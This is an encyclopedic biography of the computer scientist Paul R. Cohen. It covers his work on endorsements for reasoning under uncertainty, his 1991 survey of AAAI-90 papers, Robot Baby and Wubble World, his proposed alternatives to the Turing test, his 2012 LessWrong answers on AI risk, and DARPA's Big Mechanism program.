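# Paul R. Cohen: his career in artificial intelligence and his public views

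## Stanford and the Amherst laboratory, to 2003

Paul R. Cohen is an American computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence (AI). He trained first as a psychologist, and much of his research concerns how programs should handle uncertain knowledge and how researchers can find out whether their programs work and why. He has also managed research programs at DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for advanced research, and was the first dean of the University of Pittsburgh's School of Computing and Information. He is not Paul J. Cohen, the Stanford mathematician, or Philip R. Cohen, another AI researcher.

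Cohen earned a bachelor's degree in psychology at the University of California, San Diego, a master's in psychology at UCLA, and a doctorate in computer science and psychology at Stanford in 1983. The information below about his posts comes mainly from two pages titled *Paul Cohen*, one a University of Pittsburgh staff profile and the other a short biography in his own words from the Pittsburgh Quantum Institute (PQI).

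| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1983–2003 | University of Massachusetts Amherst: assistant professor, later professor, of computer science; director of the Experimental Knowledge Systems Laboratory |
| 2003–2008 | University of Southern California, Information Sciences Institute: deputy director of the Intelligent Systems Division; director of the Center for Research on Unexpected Events |
| 2008–2013 | University of Arizona: head of computer science; founding director of the School of Information: Science, Technology and Arts |
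| 2013–2017 | DARPA: program manager, Information Innovation Office |
| From 2017 | University of Pittsburgh: founding dean until 2020; professor of computer science |

When Cohen entered the field, its main practical hope was the expert system, a program that reproduces a specialist's judgement from knowledge written down by people, usually as if-then rules. The famous example was MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford. To build an expert system, developers interviewed a specialist and worked out the rules one at a time. A machine learning program instead improves at a task by learning from data. Machine learning dominates AI today, but in the early 1980s it was one branch among many.

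*The Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* was an attempt to cover the whole young field in one reference work, with articles on its main ideas, techniques and programs. The project developed at Stanford around Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems. Cohen edited volume III (1982) with Feigenbaum while still a doctoral student, and volume IV (1989) with Feigenbaum and Avron Barr.

### Reasons in place of numbers

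A specialist's rules are seldom certain. For example, old people tend to dislike financial risk, but plenty of them don't. Around 1980, researchers usually handled this uncertainty by attaching a number to each rule and having the program do arithmetic on the numbers. In his early work, Cohen argued against this method.

In *A Theory of Heuristic Reasoning About Uncertainty* (1983), Cohen and Grinberg use two rules from investment advice as an example. The first infers low risk tolerance from advanced age, and the expert gives it a strength of 0.6. The second infers from low risk tolerance that the client should hold mostly bonds, and its strength is 0.8. The program multiplies the two and attaches 0.48 to the advice to buy bonds. But it is unclear what the 0.6 means. It might be the share of elderly people in some sample who avoid risk, but more often it is just how strongly the expert felt.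 He presumably had reasons, but the program has only the number, so it can list the rules that led to bonds but cannot explain why anyone should believe the result.

Cohen and Grinberg's second complaint is that the force of evidence changes with circumstances. They cite a man who was convicted on eyewitness testimony before a second man who looked very similar turned up. The testimony had not changed, but it relied on the assumption that people look distinct, which had failed. A program that stores only a number for the testimony has no record of that assumption, so it has no basis for changing the number.

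They replaced the single number with endorsements, which are recorded reasons for believing or doubting a conclusion. Their example uses FOLIO, a program that asked clients about their assets and recommended how to divide them. FOLIO might estimate a client's yearly interest income at $35,000 when the client says it is $40,000.

FOLIO's estimate gets the endorsement "assumption" because it rests on an assumed interest rate, with a note that today's rates are a poor guide because they fluctuate. The client's figure gets the endorsement "direct evidence". A ranking rule puts direct evidence above assumption, so the program can adopt the client's $40,000, and it marks the result as a conflict settled by comparing endorsements.

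The program next needs the client's total income, of which interest is only one part, so it reexamines the original conflict. A gap of $5,000 matters less in a total of about $95,000, so the program may average the two figures. Later the program puts the client's tax bracket at 50% and the client puts it at 45%. The program can then give up precision and record that the bracket is certainly "high". If no method resolves a conflict well enough, the program keeps both values in case later information settles it, at the risk that the tree of possibilities will grow rapidly.

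Cohen and Grinberg hold that certainty makes sense only with respect to a task, so the program never assesses how certain a figure is in general. For example, an average good enough for estimating total income may be useless for deciding whether a portfolio earns too much interest.

Endorsements also have to be combined as one conclusion leads to the next. By default, a conclusion inherits all the endorsements of its premises, but there are exceptions. If one of two agreeing pieces of evidence is inaccurate, the conclusion need not inherit the warning about it. If both are inaccurate, the program should warn that the errors may compound. Somebody would have to write a separate set of such rules for each field of expertise.

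Defenders of probability were unimpressed. Some of them felt so poorly heard within AI that they started their own conference in 1985, according to Parsons (2009) in *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence*. That same year Peter Cheeseman of SRI International, a research institute in California, answered Cohen and Grinberg by name. His *In Defense of Probability* grants that they show "convincingly" why a program must keep track of its evidence, but denies that this calls for a new theory. A probability, properly understood, already measures belief given particular evidence, he argues, so a program should keep both the probability and the record of the evidence behind it.

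Cheeseman then argues that ranking reasons can show which of several conclusions is best supported, but not how likely it is to be right. If a doctor is considering ten diagnoses and the likeliest has only a 15% chance of being right, she may want to hold off on treatment, but a ranking alone would not show her that the chance is so low. He concludes that methods without numbers are not sufficient when a decision-maker may decline to choose.

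That objection seems right, and endorsements also had a practical weakness. *An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty*, Saffiotti's sympathetic review, calls the way they spread, combine and rank the most obscure part of the proposal. SOLOMON, Cohen's first program built on the theory, only accumulated endorsements. Its successor HMMM, which tried to recognise a person's plan, had proper rules for combining them, but by then Cohen and a co-author were suggesting that numerical weights might help after all. Saffiotti still thought the intuition sound and saw explicit reasons as a complement to numbers. Cohen's later work is consistent with that view. By 2003 he had developed a Bayesian system, one based on probability, for intelligence analysis, according to USC Viterbi (2003), the engineering school that announced his move to California.

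### The Amherst laboratory and Phoenix

At Amherst, Cohen directed the Experimental Knowledge Systems Laboratory. *Theory of Endorsements and Reasoning with Uncertainty* (Cohen, Day and colleagues, 1990), a final report to military sponsors, recounts the laboratory's first years. Around 1985 the group began to worry that endorsements had the same fault Cohen had found in numbers. A label such as "the rule might be too general" sounded meaningful, but it was unclear exactly what it meant.

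They looked for a problem in which the sources of doubt were clear, and settled on matching research proposals to agencies that might fund them. An agency that funds work on tobacco may well fund a study of nicotine, but the reverse is less likely. The program, GRANT, held a network of linked concepts and searched outward from a proposal's topics for good chains of links to an agency's interests. An endorsement was now the kind of link. An early version with 50 agencies had a hit rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 32%. Larger versions did less well, though Cohen and colleagues report that these versions still beat simple keyword search and did as well as statistical methods.

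The group's work then moved from making judgments to choosing actions. A program called CDM built up a decision in stages, and at each stage it either accepted the decision or looked for more evidence. Greater certainty takes time, money and computation, and at some point it is no longer worth pursuing. The group came to think that any account of uncertainty in AI must include a way of choosing what to do next.

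That line of work led to Phoenix, a simulation of forest fires. Software agents act as bulldozers and as the "firebosses" who direct them, and they must plan while the fire spreads. The setting is unpredictable, and even a good plan can fail if it comes too late. The researchers built Phoenix more as an instrument for experiments than as a fire-fighting tool. They could change the environment or an agent's design, run the simulation many times and measure the difference.

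One result shows the kind of reasoning Cohen wanted. A mathematical model predicted that the agents would do best if they tackled problems in a particular order, but in one of four experimental conditions they did badly. The group checked that the model described the environment correctly, and traced the failure to an assumption about how the agents worked. Cohen argued that, because the agents were designed, the group should redesign them so that the assumption held, rather than correct the model as a natural scientist would. He reasoned that a corrected model would only be a formal description of a bad design.

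### The survey of AAAI-90

Cohen had learned experimental method and statistics as a routine part of studying psychology. He recalls on his website that by the early 1990s he sensed that AI researchers rarely made and tested empirical claims, but he had no data, so he collected some. *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen 1991) reports on the papers of AAAI-90, the 1990 meeting of the main American AI conference, held in Boston that summer. One person read all 160 papers and classified 150 of them, leaving out ten that he either did not understand or could not fit into the classification scheme.

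| What the paper contained | Share or number of the 150 |
|---|---|
| At least one example | 89% |
| Some analysis | 69% |
| Trials beyond a single example | 42% |
| A demonstration of performance | 30% |
| Hypotheses or predictions | 17% |
| Unexpected results | 8 papers |
| Negative results | 4 papers |

Cohen was lenient about demonstrations, counting any paper that measured anything over a reasonably large sample of problems. He was stricter about hypotheses. He did not count "our technique solves the problem", because nearly every paper claimed that. He also excluded proofs about how slowly an algorithm runs in the worst case, which were very common, because they don't show how often the worst case arises. Counting those proofs as predictions would give a figure well above 17%.

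Nearly all the papers took one of two approaches. Cohen classed 104 as model-centred. These defined formal models, proved theorems and analysed algorithms, mostly on small abstract puzzles such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Another 37 were system-centred and described large programs for realistic tasks. Only eight were hybrids, and one paper fitted nowhere. Of the model-centred papers, 76% used abstract examples or none, while 84% of the system-centred and hybrid papers together used natural examples or simulated versions of natural ones. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in ten thousand times.

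Among papers that described repeated trials on a task, 91% of the model-centred ones demonstrated performance, compared with 36% of the system-centred ones. Cohen had expected the system builders to be the ones who showed their programs working. Analysis was also more common in model-centred papers, at 79% against 43%. Some sign of an expectation (a hypothesis, a follow-up of a result, a surprise, a failure) appeared in 22% of model-centred papers, 11% of system-centred ones and five of the eight hybrids.

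Cohen traces the familiar complaints about AI research, from weak evaluation to unrealistic assumptions, to a separation between models and systems. Theorists did not connect their models to working systems, so they could spend years on paradoxes that never come up in practice, while builders had no models to predict how their systems would behave. "My system produces this behaviour" is not a hypothesis, he argues, because nobody had claimed that such a program could not exist. Often the behaviour was defined only by the program, so "scheduling" meant whatever the part named "scheduler" did. A demonstration also does not show why the program works, when it will fail or whether another design would do better.

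Builders could cite Douglas Lenat and Feigenbaum, Cohen's co-editor, who had argued that intelligence is so poorly understood that the best course is to write programs, run them and look for surprises. Cohen replied that nobody can be surprised without an expectation, and that an expectation requires some model, however rough, of what the program ought to do.

The remedy he proposed goes by the name MAD, for modelling, analysis and design. The researcher works out which features of the environment matter, models how design and environment together cause behaviour, builds or rebuilds the system, predicts what it will do, tests the prediction, explains what went wrong, and then generalises the model to other systems. No paper at AAAI-90 did all of this, but a few came close. Steven Minton and colleagues studied a method for repairing a faulty schedule: take an item that breaks a rule and give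 it the value that breaks the fewest. They derived a limit on the chance that such a repair is a mistake:

Pr(mistake) ≤ (k − 1) · e^(−2(pc − d)²/c)

Here k is the number of values an item can take, c the number of constraints on it, p the chance that a wrong value violates any one of them, and d the number of items still wrong. When d is small compared with pc, the right-hand side is tiny and the method is reliable. As d rises towards pc, the guarantee disappears. The formula predicts, before anyone runs the program, that the method will work well near a solution and offer little guidance far from one. Cohen wanted results like this, which relate a program's behaviour to a measurable property of its problem.

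Cohen was unenthusiastic about the solution others were proposing. DARPA had begun to promote benchmarks, standard tests on which everyone's programs compete. He thought these were useful for exploration and better than unsupported claims, but he held that researchers ran few experiments because they had few hypotheses, and that benchmarks added only demonstrations. In 2005 he returned to the design of shared tests and proposed challenge problems, which are shared tasks for measuring and directing progress in a research field.

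Cohen also answers several objections. One is that complex programs are unpredictable in principle. He replies that a designer needs only rough predictions, and can often get them by modelling a single bottleneck. Another is that a predictable program must be dull. He says that creativity is mostly variation on a theme, and that one can predict the theme without predicting each variation, though he admits that he lacks the space and the expertise to go further. Some fear that early mathematics makes researchers miss surprises, but he knows of no science that formal models have held back, provided the models stayed in contact with the subject. Others object that theory arrives too late to help. The probabilistic account of MYCIN's numbers, for instance, came a decade after MYCIN. Cohen concedes this, and takes it as a reason to develop models and systems side by side.

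The last and hardest objection came from Matt Ginsberg, an AI theorist, who had told Cohen that building AI systems was premature, just as medieval chemists could not have turned lead into gold before the invention of nuclear physics. Cohen answers that AI aims at both theory and working systems, and that the same people should pursue them together. This addresses who should do the work, but not Ginsberg's point about timing. Cohen offers no real argument that the theory of 1990 was advanced enough to guide design.

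Cohen acknowledges that the survey's main limit is the lack of a reliability study, in which a second reader classifies the same papers. Without one, he could not be confident that another person would get similar numbers. The line between "informal analysis" and "no analysis" of a system was especially subjective. Cohen also knew which camp a paper belonged to when he filled in the rest of the form, though the surprising result about demonstrations suggests that he did not simply find what he was looking for. The counts are so lopsided that moderate errors would not change the overall pattern. His claim that the split between the camps causes the bad habits, and that joining the camps would cure them, is weaker because it rests on quoted passages and eight hybrid papers.

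### Teaching researchers to experiment

The survey was meant to change practice. *Center for Artificial Intelligence*, a final report by Lesser, Cohen and Lehnert to the US Office of Naval Research, describes two efforts that followed at Amherst. DARPA and the National Science Foundation funded a workshop on AI methodology in June 1991, and a summer school used Phoenix to teach graduate students to model agents, design experiments and analyse the results statistically.

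Cohen's 1995 textbook, *Empirical Methods for Artificial Intelligence*, brought this teaching to readers beyond Amherst. It starts with exploratory data analysis, which means looking for patterns in the data before testing anything, then covers the design of experiments, hypothesis tests and methods that use a computer's speed in place of textbook formulas. One of these methods is randomisation, which shuffles the data many times to show what chance alone would produce. Later parts cover how to explain a program's performance, rather than just measure it, and how to work out how far a result will apply to other programs and tasks. A psychology student would have found much of this familiar, but it was new to treat a computer program as something whose behaviour has to be studied by experiment even though the researcher can read every line of it.

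Late in his Amherst years, Cohen applied the same statistical thinking to machine learning. Learning programs typically score many candidates, such as the possible questions to ask at each branch of a decision tree, and keep the one with the highest score. He and David Jensen showed that three known faults of these programs came from the single oversight of evaluating the winner as if it had been the only candidate. Cohen's other projects in this period included Robot Baby, about a robot that learns the meanings of words.

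Suppose a useless candidate has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If there are 20 such candidates and their luck is independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 0.36, so at least one passes about 64% of the time. A researcher who sees only the best candidate and applies the 5% test to it will usually think he has found something.

Seen this way, the three faults look alike. A program picks the wrong attribute when some attributes offer more ways to split the data, and so more chances to score well by luck. It overfits when it keeps adding pieces to a model, because one of the many possible additions will always seem to help. It "oversearches" when a longer search finds a model that scores better on the data at hand but predicts new data worse.

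Three methods guard against false winners. The simplest, the Bonferroni adjustment, divides the permitted error by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each must pass at 0.25% instead of 5%, which brings the chance of a false winner back down to just under 5%. That rule is too strict when candidates resemble one another, but randomisation can handle them. The program repeats its entire search on shuffled data to measure how high the best score gets by chance. In cross-validation, the program chooses its winner on one part of the data and scores it on another.

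## Southern California and Arizona, and his answers on AI risk, 2003 to 2013

In 2003 Cohen moved to the Information Sciences Institute of the University of Southern California (USC), where he helped run the work on intelligent systems. He left in 2008 to head the computer science department at the University of Arizona. Two colleagues from the institute, Clayton Morrison and Yu-Han Chang, joined the department at about the same time, according to the University of Arizona's *Events & News* (2008). In 2010 Arizona opened its School of Information: Science, Technology and Arts with Cohen as founding director, so he "got to give the first seminar", according to his website.

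He also published work in these years on an arithmetic tutoring program and a simulator of terrorist threats. His longest-running project was an attempt to get machines to learn what words mean.

### Robot Baby and Wubble World

The project began at Amherst under the name Robot Baby. A medical program can store the statement that a patient has a fever and reason with it correctly, but only the people who wrote the program know what a fever is. In *Robot Baby 2001*, Cohen, Oates and colleagues wanted a program to learn such meanings for itself. Adapting a definition from the philosopher Fred Dretske, they called something inside a program meaningful if it reliably indicates a condition in the world and the program uses it to decide what to do. By that definition, a sonar reading that warns of a collision is meaningful to a robot that steers by it.

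The laboratory's wheeled robot recorded its sensor readings ten times a second. People cut the recordings into episodes, such as rolling past a cup, and an algorithm grouped similar episodes and kept a typical one from each group. Matt Schmill, a doctoral student, showed that the robot could use these typical episodes to make simple plans. But nothing in the typical episode of rolling past a cup represented the cup itself, so the robot could not have obeyed the command "turn toward the cup".

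Tim Oates, another student, worked on the words. His program, PERUSE, found recurring patterns in recorded speech and linked them to sensor readings. The hard part is that a listener doesn't know which aspect of a scene the speaker has in mind. Take the word "square", and let x be the ratio of an object's height to its width. Oates defined the meaning of a word as a probability:

meaning = Pr(the speaker uses the word | the speaker is talking about this ratio, and its value is x)

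For "square" this probability is highest when x is near 1. But the robot can only observe how often people say "square" when x has a given value, whether they are talking about shape, colour or something else. Oates devised an algorithm to infer the word's meaning from that frequency. Cohen and colleagues report that the robot could then respond to spoken commands and translate words between English, German and Mandarin Chinese. People had designed the part of the program that picked out objects in the robot's view, though.

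The next study dealt with verbs. For *Information Theory and Representation in Associative Word Learning*, Burns, Sutton and colleagues filmed a robot making five simple movements and collected 81 written descriptions of the films. They reduced each description by hand to a subject, a verb and an object, and an algorithm then looked for phrases that went with particular changes in the robot's heading and position. It linked "turns left" to a negative change in heading and no change in position. The robot could also use these values as an instruction, so it turned left when given the phrase "robot turns left".

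In *Dynamic Maps as Representations of Verbs*, Cohen also proposed that verbs for interactions between two things differ in the patterns of movement they describe before, during and after contact. A nudge and a shove, for instance, both involve contact but differ in speed and force. In *Maps for Verbs*, Cohen, Morrison and Cannon (2005) showed preschool children films based on this scheme and found that the movement in a film predicted which words the children used for it.

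At USC, Cohen's research moved from the robot to a character in a computer game. *Wubble World* (Hewlett, Hoversten and colleagues, 2007) describes a virtual world in which children teach English to creatures called wubbles. The game was partly a way to collect data, since the computer could record the exact state of the scene behind every sentence a child typed. It also reflected the view, presented in *Learning in Wubble World* (Hewlett, Kerr and colleagues, 2007), that children master language so quickly because competent speakers help them by relating language to what is going on around them. The paper contrasts this with machines, which get "at best shallow semantics" from "gigabytes of text".

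When a child types "go to the cylinder" and the wubble hasn't seen the word "cylinder" before, it starts by giving equal weight to every colour, size and shape the word might refer to. It imagines an object by drawing at random from those weights, and compares it with the objects in the room. If it is still unsure which one the child means, it asks her to point. It then raises the weights that match the object she chose. After a few cylinders of different colours, most of the weight for shape is on "cylinder", while the weights for colour are still spread out. The program relies more on features whose weights are concentrated, so the wubble would pick a red cylinder over a blue cube even if it had imagined a blue cylinder.

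Kerr, Cohen and Chang (2008), in *Learning and Playing in Wubble World*, tested this with ten children aged 11 to 14. Each child had to get a wubble to build a staircase to an apple and line up objects by height. The children could use only the six verbs the wubbles already knew, such as "jump" and "pick up". The researchers chose 23 other words from the transcripts and wrote down an ideal meaning for each. For "blue", the ideal gives the colour blue a probability of 1 and leaves shape and size at their frequencies in the game. They then measured how far the learned weights were from the ideal ones.

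Over the children's 957 sentences, the average distance fell, so the wubbles were getting closer to the right meanings. But "blue" improved at first and then got slightly worse, because the last eight blue objects were all the same size and the program treated size as part of the meaning. One girl tried to teach her wubble the word "end" with commands like "move to the end of the orange cubes". The wubble had no way to represent a place in a row, and it learned that "end" meant something short and orange. The girl thought the lesson had worked until the researchers explained what had happened. Kerr and colleagues concluded that people can't help seeing intelligence in artifacts.

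The experiment is fair evidence that the method works for words that fit the features the programmers supplied. It is weaker evidence that machines can learn language the way children do, since the researchers also supplied the grammar and the verbs and chose which words to score. Kerr and colleagues acknowledged that a wubble could not learn "the bigger one", which depends on a comparison, or "the one I want", which depends on what someone else is thinking.

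In a follow-up, a graduate student secretly played a dragon that had to cooperate with a child's wubble. When the researchers replaced the child's words with nonsense, the student could still guess their meaning because he knew what he and the child were trying to do. In another game the children talked to each other by voice, but speech recognition worked less well, transcribing one girl's excited instructions about a sheep as "Shell Oil found new oysters in Azerbaijan".

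In Arizona the group returned to studying verbs. In *A framework for teaching and executing verb phrases*, Hewlett, Walsh and Cohen (2011) had people teach a simulated robot commands by demonstration, and the robot could then carry them out in new surroundings. That year Cohen and Ian Fasel won a five-year, $3 million DARPA grant for the Robotoddler project, according to Control Engineering's *Robotic intelligence expected to improve with faculty grant* (2011). Cohen called the project's goal, a robot that knew a few hundred words, "deceptively simple". He compared the hospital delivery robots of the time to trains on tracks because nobody could tell them anything.

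### What should replace the Turing test

In his 2005 article *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, based on a 2004 talk, Cohen asked which shared problems would help AI researchers make progress. He had complained in his 1991 survey that benchmarks only produced more demonstrations, and in this article he tried to describe a better challenge problem.

In the best-known version of Alan Turing's test, a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. Cohen concluded that Turing had given the field "a goal, not a test". He liked the test's breadth, because a program could hardly pass without being able to do many other things. But passing was so far out of reach that almost nobody in AI tried. When he asked one program in a yearly competition whether its nose was near its eyes, it replied, "Such is Human Perversity." The test also returns only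 a yes or a no. Cohen compared failing it to getting a form letter after a job interview, when you learn that you were turned down but not what to do differently next time.

He thought a good challenge should be only slightly too hard for current programs and should get harder every year. Success should be easy to define, and the scoring should show researchers exactly what went wrong. Entry should be cheap, and teams should share their technology so that newcomers can start from last year's best program. His model was robot soccer, whose organisers aim to have robots beat the human world champions within fifty years. They held the first tabletop matches on an ordinary ping-pong table so that nobody had to build a special one.

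One of his own examples was "Handy Andy", named after a college student who wrote term papers for other students at up to $25 a page. The program had to write a five-page report on any subject, such as how to buy penny stocks or why the druids wore woad. Five pages gave it enough room to make revealing mistakes. Cohen expected the first entries to be little more than scraps of web pages stuck together, and he didn't mind. He preferred a program that wrote "crummy" reports on everything to one that wrote excellent reports on a few subjects, because he doubted that the excellent one would ever expand to others.

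This reflected Cohen's view that AI should not follow the usual scientific strategy of dividing a problem into parts and solving each separately. He proposed a "developmental" strategy modelled on children, who do many things badly but are complete agents from the start and improve at all of them. He argued that if robot soccer had begun with separate contests in vision and navigation, the field would probably still be waiting for its first full game. One example can't show that the strategy is right for AI in general, and he presented his criteria as conjectures for others to test.

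Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can now do what both tests require. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program and then say which was the person. The judges chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when its instructions told it to play a certain kind of character, and much less often when they didn't. That supports Cohen's complaint about the test, since changing the program's manner made so much difference to the result. Ordinary chatbots can also do the Handy Andy task of searching the web and writing a report on almost any subject within minutes, and teachers worry about students handing in these reports.

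Cohen was right about breadth. Early language models wrote poor text on every subject, and later ones improved on all of them. But the route was very different from Robot Baby. The models learned mostly from the gigabytes of text that his group had thought would yield only shallow semantics, without a child pointing at objects to teach them. The 2005 article was more cautious on this point than the Wubble World papers. Another of its challenges was a program that learns language by reading, and Cohen wrote that it was worth finding out whether a machine could learn to understand text from text alone.

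### The interview on AI risk

In 2011 the blogger Alexander Kruel began emailing AI researchers about the dangers of AI and posting their replies on LessWrong, a community blog where many members took those dangers seriously. Cohen's answers probably appeared in early 2012, because another researcher in the same instalment links to a newspaper article dated January 8, 2012.

Kruel first asked for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Cohen gave no dates, while two other researchers in the instalment put the 50% date at 2030. He saw little reason to think people wanted a complete, autonomous machine scientist, and expected "another few decades" of assistants and programs that handle parts of scientific work. He was more hopeful about projects that combine machines with many volunteers,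 such as Galaxy Zoo, in which the public classifies galaxies.

Kruel next asked how much harder it would be to go from human-level AI to something substantially better. Cohen replied that it "isn't hard to do better than humans", and mentioned expert systems, chess programs and Google's search engine. These are all specialized systems, so they are weak evidence about the general system Kruel was asking about.

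Asked whether AI would ever overwhelmingly outperform humans at academic research, Cohen said that sixty years of AI had taught one basic lesson, that "generality is hard, specialization is easy". He reasoned that because scientists specialise too, a narrow area of science should be easier to automate than the common sense a household robot needs. He thought it very likely that machines would do much of the creative work in some areas of science, as well as the drudgery.

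Kruel also asked whether an AI with human-level general reasoning might improve itself to vastly superhuman ability within hours, days or a few years. Cohen said getting to human level was the hardest part. He was "quite sure" that a machine that could really read and understand would become vastly more productive than people within days, weeks or months, but he said the first step was "still well beyond our grasp". Machine reading later became a large part of his work at DARPA.

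Cohen gave the same answer when asked how important it was to make AI provably safe before building such a system. He said that AI at the time consisted of highly specialised assistants, so people kept control and made the ethical decisions themselves. He added that nobody could go further without solving vision, language, reading and reasoning.

The last question was about human extinction. Cohen said that from his perspective the risk was "near zero", and that the danger came mostly from people. He thought people were much more likely to wreck their universities and fight over the remaining water and land, and that they would destroy the research that could produce intelligent machines before they destroyed the planet.

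But Kruel had asked for a conditional probability: how likely is extinction if someone does build a self-modifying AI without proof that it is safe? Cohen seems to have answered a different question, namely how likely AI is to cause extinction at all. The two are related as follows:

Pr(extinction by such an AI) = Pr(someone builds it) × Pr(extinction by it | someone builds it)

If nobody is close to building the machine, the left-hand side is tiny for the foreseeable future, however dangerous the machine would be. All of Cohen's reasons, including his prediction that people would destroy their research base first, are about whether anyone will build the machine, not whether it would be safe.

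His answers also don't fit together well. If a machine could go from reading to vastly outproducing people within months, there would be little time to work on safety after the breakthrough, which is a reason to start early that Cohen didn't address. His point about control applies to specialised assistants, which people at LessWrong were not especially worried about.

The questions were partly to blame. One commenter on the forum suggested presenting strange scenarios as hypotheticals ("suppose that in 100 years it will become possible...") and asking separately how likely the assumptions were and what would follow from them. That might have prevented the confusion in Cohen's last answer. Kruel objected that such wording would push people towards the desired reply. Others doubted that researchers knew what "provably friendly" meant or had read the arguments behind the questions, and one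 thought the answers were therefore not very informative. Kruel reworded the question about safety, but he thought the interesting part was how the experts interpreted his questions.

His forecast of assistants has partly held up. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a specialised scientific tool of the kind he expected, and two of its developers shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But language models, which are general-purpose programs, have also become capable at technical work. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

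Cohen seems to have overestimated how quickly progress would follow once a machine could read. Language models have been able to answer questions about what they read for several years, and their progress since then has come through successive models that took a great deal of human work. Cohen could reply that these models don't understand what they read in the sense he meant. But he based his low estimate of the risk on how far away general AI was, and that reason is much weaker now than it was in 2012.

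## Programs at DARPA, 2013 to 2017

In 2013 Cohen went to DARPA on loan from the University of Arizona. DARPA's program managers choose a problem, turn it into a program with a budget and a schedule, fund outside teams to do the research, and check the teams' progress. Cohen set the problems and helped shape the tests, and the teams wrote the software. Joshua Elliott, who managed a program Cohen designed, directed almost $600 million of research money in six years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Joshua Elliott*.

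### Big Mechanism

DARPA launched Big Mechanism in 2014. The name refers to the webs of cause and effect in complicated systems such as economies, climates and cells. Cohen argued that having a lot of data about such a system is not the same as understanding it. Scientists have worked out many of the causes, but the findings are scattered over so many papers and databases that "no single human can understand a really complicated system in its entirety", as he put it in DARPA's announcement. He wanted software that would gather the findings into a causal model, which describes what causes what in a system and can predict the effect of an intervention, such as giving a patient a drug.

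The program's test case was signalling in cancer cells. A cell responds to its surroundings through chains of proteins, in which one protein changes the next by adding or removing a chemical group. Faults in these chains can lead to cancer, but each paper describes only a few of the links. According to MITRE (2018), the research organisation that evaluated the program, the choice was also practical because biologists already had standard vocabularies and databases of known links, and more than a million papers were openly available.

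The work had three stages. In the first, machine reading, a program extracts structured statements from ordinary text such as journal articles. The second, assembly, joins the statements into a model, and the third, reasoning, uses the model to explain what happens in experiments. The budget was $45 million, according to *Artificial Intelligence Versus the Scientist* (Williams, 2015), a blog post about Jia You's report on the program in *Science*. DARPA funded 12 teams for a four-and-a-half-year program, according to Pharmafile's *How 'deep reading' of the scientific literature will benefit pharma* (2015).

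MITRE credits Cohen with originating the program and shaping its evaluation framework. Stephen Jameson managed the program to completion after Cohen left. The tests resembled the challenge problems Cohen had called for in 2005. Teams worked on common tasks and shared technology, and each new test moved them on to the next stage before they had perfected the last one. But several teams dropped plans to extract information about experimental methods because the tests gave no credit for it.

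### From a sentence to a working model

INDRA, a program from Harvard Medical School, can turn a sentence into a model. *From word models to executable models of signaling networks using automated assembly* (Gyori, Bachman and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "MEK1 phosphorylates ERK2 at threonine 185 and tyrosine 187". MEK1 and ERK2 are proteins. Phosphorylating a protein means attaching a phosphate group to it, which often switches it on. Threonine 185 and tyrosine 187 are two places on ERK2 where MEK1 can attach one.

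A language program called TRIPS works out the grammar of the sentence and looks up the protein names. Most proteins have several names, so it matches "MEK1" to the standard gene name MAP2K1 and "ERK2" to MAPK1. INDRA then fills in a statement with slots for the protein that acts, the protein it acts on and the place where the change happens. INDRA makes two statements from this sentence, one for each place. If the text leaves out a detail, INDRA leaves that slot empty.

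These statements don't specify the intermediate steps of the reaction or how fast it goes, so the user chooses how much detail to add. In the simplest version, MEK1 changes ERK2 in a single step, at a rate proportional to the amounts of both. In a more realistic version, the two proteins first join, and they may separate again before anything happens. Let E be the amount of free MEK1, S the amount of unchanged ERK2, C the amount of the joined pair and P the amount of phosphorylated ERK2. For one of the two places, the main equations are:

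dC/dt = k₁ES − (k₂ + k₃)C

dP/dt = k₃C

Here k₁ is the rate at which the proteins join, k₂ the rate at which they separate unchanged, and k₃ the rate at which the joined pair produces phosphorylated ERK2. Once nearly all the MEK1 is paired with ERK2, adding more ERK2 hardly speeds up the reaction. The single-step version leaves out this effect, but it has one unknown constant instead of three. INDRA fills in plausible default values, and a standard solver calculates how the amounts change over time.

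Running a model can expose gaps in a verbal explanation. A published diagram explained why p53, a protein that responds to DNA damage, becomes active in pulses after one kind of damage. Gyori and colleagues translated the diagram into simple English sentences and gave them to INDRA, but in the resulting model p53 didn't pulse. The group had to add steps that the diagram left out, including one in which a protein called ATM activates itself. The wording also affected the result in a more detailed version, where "Active ATM phosphorylates another ATM molecule" produced pulses but "ATM phosphorylates itself" did not.

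The group also modelled how melanoma cells recover from the drug vemurafenib. Their first model, built from 14 sentences, had 99 equations and showed no recovery. After they added two more mechanisms from the research literature, the model grew to 353 equations and the suppressed signal returned to about 30% of its maximum. They didn't fit the model to data, so the result shows only that the explanation could work.

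In all these examples, people wrote the sentences for the program. INDRA accepted many phrasings, but not all: it understood "Wip1 inactivates ATM" but couldn't interpret "Wip1 makes ATM inactive". Research papers are much harder for a program to read than sentences written for it.

### Reading at scale

In a February 2015 evaluation, the best reading program extracted 40% of the relevant information, according to You's report in *Science*. According to the article in Pharmafile, co-written by the leader of one of the teams, the best existing systems typically captured just over 30% of the information in a paper, and the project's goal was 70–80%.

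MITRE then ran a larger test in which four teams' programs had a week to read 1,000 papers. Biologists compared a sample of the extracted interactions with the sentences they came from and found that 23% to 63% were right, depending on the team. The programs also produced many duplicates and a lot of background information that the papers only repeated from earlier work.

Eight scientists with little experience of this kind of work did the same task on 37 of the papers. On average, 85% of the interactions they recorded were right. But they were bad at looking up the proteins in standard databases, and sometimes chose the gorilla or opossum version. Of 40 entries that MITRE checked in detail, only three had the right interaction and the right database entry for both proteins. When programs corrected the look-ups, that share rose from 7.5% to 73%.

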